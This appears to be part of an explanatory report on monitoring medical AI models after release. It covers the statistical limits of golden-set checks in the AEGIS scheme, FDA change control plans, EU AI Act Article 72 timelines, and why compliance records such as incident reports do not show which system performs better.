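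### How often chance would cross them

The drift score produced no false alarms in 100 batches of each size from Hospital A itself. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

The sensitivity rules are much more vulnerable to chance. If sepsis was as common in the golden set as in the first training set (8.8%), about 360 of the 4,067 patients had it, and missing six more of them would be enough to trigger a review. To measure how stable the decisions were, the researchers resampled the golden set 1,000 times. The review in assessment 7 recurred in only 59% of the resamples. When the first version was compared with its own recorded score, it kept its approval in 75% of the resamples and lost it in the rest, even though the model had not changed.

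The alarm for the version in use is based on even fewer cases. An ordinary batch of about 1,626 patients would include about 143 with sepsis, so the measured sensitivity would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. Even if a version's true sensitivity stayed at 74.5%, its measured sensitivity would be at least 2 to 3 points lower in about 20% to 30% of batches. A hospital that ran the check every month would almost certainly have a false alarm within a year.

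For small samples, Afdideh and colleagues recommend a *non-inferiority test*. The manufacturer calculates a confidence interval for the change in sensitivity and accepts the new version only if the loss at the lower end of the interval is acceptable. They thought 4,067 patients were enough to skip this test, but sensitivity is calculated only from the roughly 360 who had sepsis.

A new version can fail this test even if it is as good as the old one. Suppose two equally good versions disagree about 30 of those 360 patients. The 95% interval would extend about 3 points on either side of zero, so the new version would fail if the largest acceptable loss were 1.5 points. The golden set would need about 1,400 patients with sepsis to give an equally good version even a 50% chance of passing. A manufacturer without that many cases has to allow a larger loss or accept a high risk of rejecting good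 updates.

### When a fixed test set ages

A golden set is a fixed sample of patients from one place and period. In the brain tumour example, it consists of post-treatment scans of 200 patients. Later batches contained pre-treatment scans, which look different. The researchers scored each version by the Dice coefficient, which measures how much its tumour outline overlaps with an expert's, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

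Between assessments 7 and 11, the score on the newest scans rose from 0.892 to 0.931, while the golden-set score fell from 0.742 to 0.707. The rules rejected every version after the seventh. Rejecting them would be right for a hospital that scans only treated patients, but could be wrong for a hospital that now scans mostly untreated patients. To know which version suits which hospital, the manufacturer needs separate golden sets for treated and untreated patients.

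The choice of baseline also matters. In this example, each new version had to do at least as well as the last approved one. A lucky score therefore raises the bar for every later version. The researchers also tried allowing a loss of up to 0.019, which created the opposite problem:

| Assessment | Score | Compared with the last approved version | Compared with version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.742 | – | – |
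| 8 | 0.723 | Approve | Approve |
| 9 | 0.714 | Approve | Reject |
| 10 | 0.706 | Approve | Reject |
| 11 | 0.707 | Approve | Reject |
| 12 | 0.698 | Approve | Reject |

Each approval lowered the baseline for the next, so five acceptable steps added up to a loss of 0.044. The sepsis rules avoid this by always using the first approved version as the baseline.

Repeated use weakens a golden set even if the patients stay the same. Suppose developers try ten equally good versions on the sepsis golden set and keep the one with the highest sensitivity. If any two versions disagree on 30 of the 360 patients, as before, the winner's score will be about 1.7 points too high on average. Keeping the golden set out of training doesn't prevent this, because the developers have used its answers to choose a version. They should choose between versions on other data and use the golden set only for the final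 check.

A manufacturer can replace an ageing golden set by collecting a second one from recent patients and running the old and new versions of the model on both sets before retiring the older set. Otherwise, it can't tell whether a change in score comes from the model or from the new patients.

### What the demonstration leaves unproved

The researchers built assessments 6 to 10 to produce particular outputs, so the sepsis example mainly confirms that the software follows its rules. It is unknown whether the decisions would help patients. The data were old, and every label was available at once, whereas sepsis labels took up to two weeks to arrive in Kopanitsa's hospital study.

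Afdideh and colleagues acknowledge that the drift score can't detect either concept drift or a change in how inputs combine when each looks normal on its own. They did not measure how much staff time the scheme needs, which could be considerable because experts have to confirm the labels of every new batch.

The example also handles bad data poorly. In assessment 10, 25,000 of the 48,994 training records were corrupted. The rules rejected the resulting model, but the example keeps every batch in the training data even after a rejection, so the next version would have learned from the same corrupted records. The scheme's general design is safer, because experts review a batch before it joins the training data.

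### Predetermined change control plans in the US

Afdideh and colleagues intend AEGIS to help manufacturers meet US and EU rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application to sell a device. The plan describes the intended changes, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. The FDA's final guidance on these plans dates from August 2025 and is not legally binding.

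AEGIS fits this arrangement fairly well, since the manufacturer has to set its criteria in advance. The researchers treat an approval as a change within the plan and link a rejection to a new submission. The second link doesn't always hold, because a manufacturer that abandons a rejected version has nothing to submit.

### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release, collect performance data and update the technical documentation, according to *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026). The 2024 text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, also required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan by 2 February 2026.

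The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed that requirement. Providers still need a monitoring plan, but the Commission now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The regulation also postponed the main rules for high-risk systems:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
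| 2 December 2027 | Rules start for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules start for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 72 is in a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the article covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that define them have been postponed, so it appears to have little practical effect until those provisions apply.

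Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Whether a regularly retrained model stays exempt therefore depends on which updates count as significant. Under the Act, providers don't need a new conformity assessment for changes they planned and documented in advance, but Afdideh and colleagues note that the boundary is unclear and that the EU has no equivalent of the FDA's plans.

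The rules for medical devices could change again. MedTech Europe, a trade association, reported in May 2026 that devices would remain subject to both the AI Act and the EU's existing device law. But the Commission had proposed in December 2025 exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements, as Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. Under that proposal, Article 72 would no longer apply to them directly, though the device law would still require manufacturers to monitor them after sale.

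Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, with the rest still in development. The US and EU rules, like the security control CA-7, require organisations to analyse their monitoring data but leave them to choose the statistics and thresholds.

### Why compliance data may not support claims about performance

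A manufacturer that follows these rules will accumulate records of approvals, alarms and incidents, and may want to cite them as proof that its system is better than a competitor's. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that these records often can't support such a claim, because regulators and companies collect them for other purposes.

The main example is self-driving cars. California required companies to report each *disengagement*, when a car leaves automated mode, during road tests. A company that tests on quiet roads can report fewer disengagements than one that tests in heavy traffic, even if their software is equally good. The reports also left out tests on private roads and in other states. Some federal crash reports are incomplete or unverified, several may describe the same crash, and none include the distance driven.

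Invented figures for two medical AI products show how much these details matter:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 12 | 6 |
| Patients | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| Reported incidents per 100,000 patients | 3 | 6 |
| Share of incidents that staff report | 20% | 60% |
| Actual incidents per 100,000 patients | 15 | 10 |

Product A looks worse by the number of reports, better by the rate per patient, and worse again after a correction for unreported incidents. If its patients were also sicker, adjusting for that might change the ranking again.

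Some kinds of failure never appear in adverse event reports. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of the FDA's adverse event database that found 943 reports for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, little more than one per device. A gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as an adverse event, so a lack of reports is not evidence that a device is still accurate.

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before they interpret operational data. It starts with the claim they want to make and specifies:

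- the ability they want to measure, and why the recorded events reflect it;
- the number of patients, miles or requests in which an event could have occurred;
- the users and conditions that the claim covers;
- how people or software detect, classify and record events;
- who controls the data, who chose the comparison and how outsiders can check it.

A study of Waymo's driverless cars meets more of these conditions than the public reports do. It compares the cars' crash rates over 7.14 million miles with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison still depends on whether the benchmarks reflect similar roads and driving conditions. Waymo's involvement gave the researchers access to the mileage data but makes independent replication more important.

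The contract is a proposal that Lin and colleagues have not tested on a real evaluation. It implies that organisations should decide before release what to record, because they may be unable to reconstruct missing data later.

AEGIS requires manufacturers to log the scores, thresholds, data sets and reasons for each decision. An auditor could use this log to check whether a manufacturer followed its own rules. But the auditor couldn't tell which of two manufacturers has the safer model by counting alarms, because each sets its own thresholds and looser thresholds tend to produce fewer alarms. For a fair comparison, both models would have to make predictions for the same recent patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same time limit, and the manufacturers would have to publish how many patients had no confirmed label.
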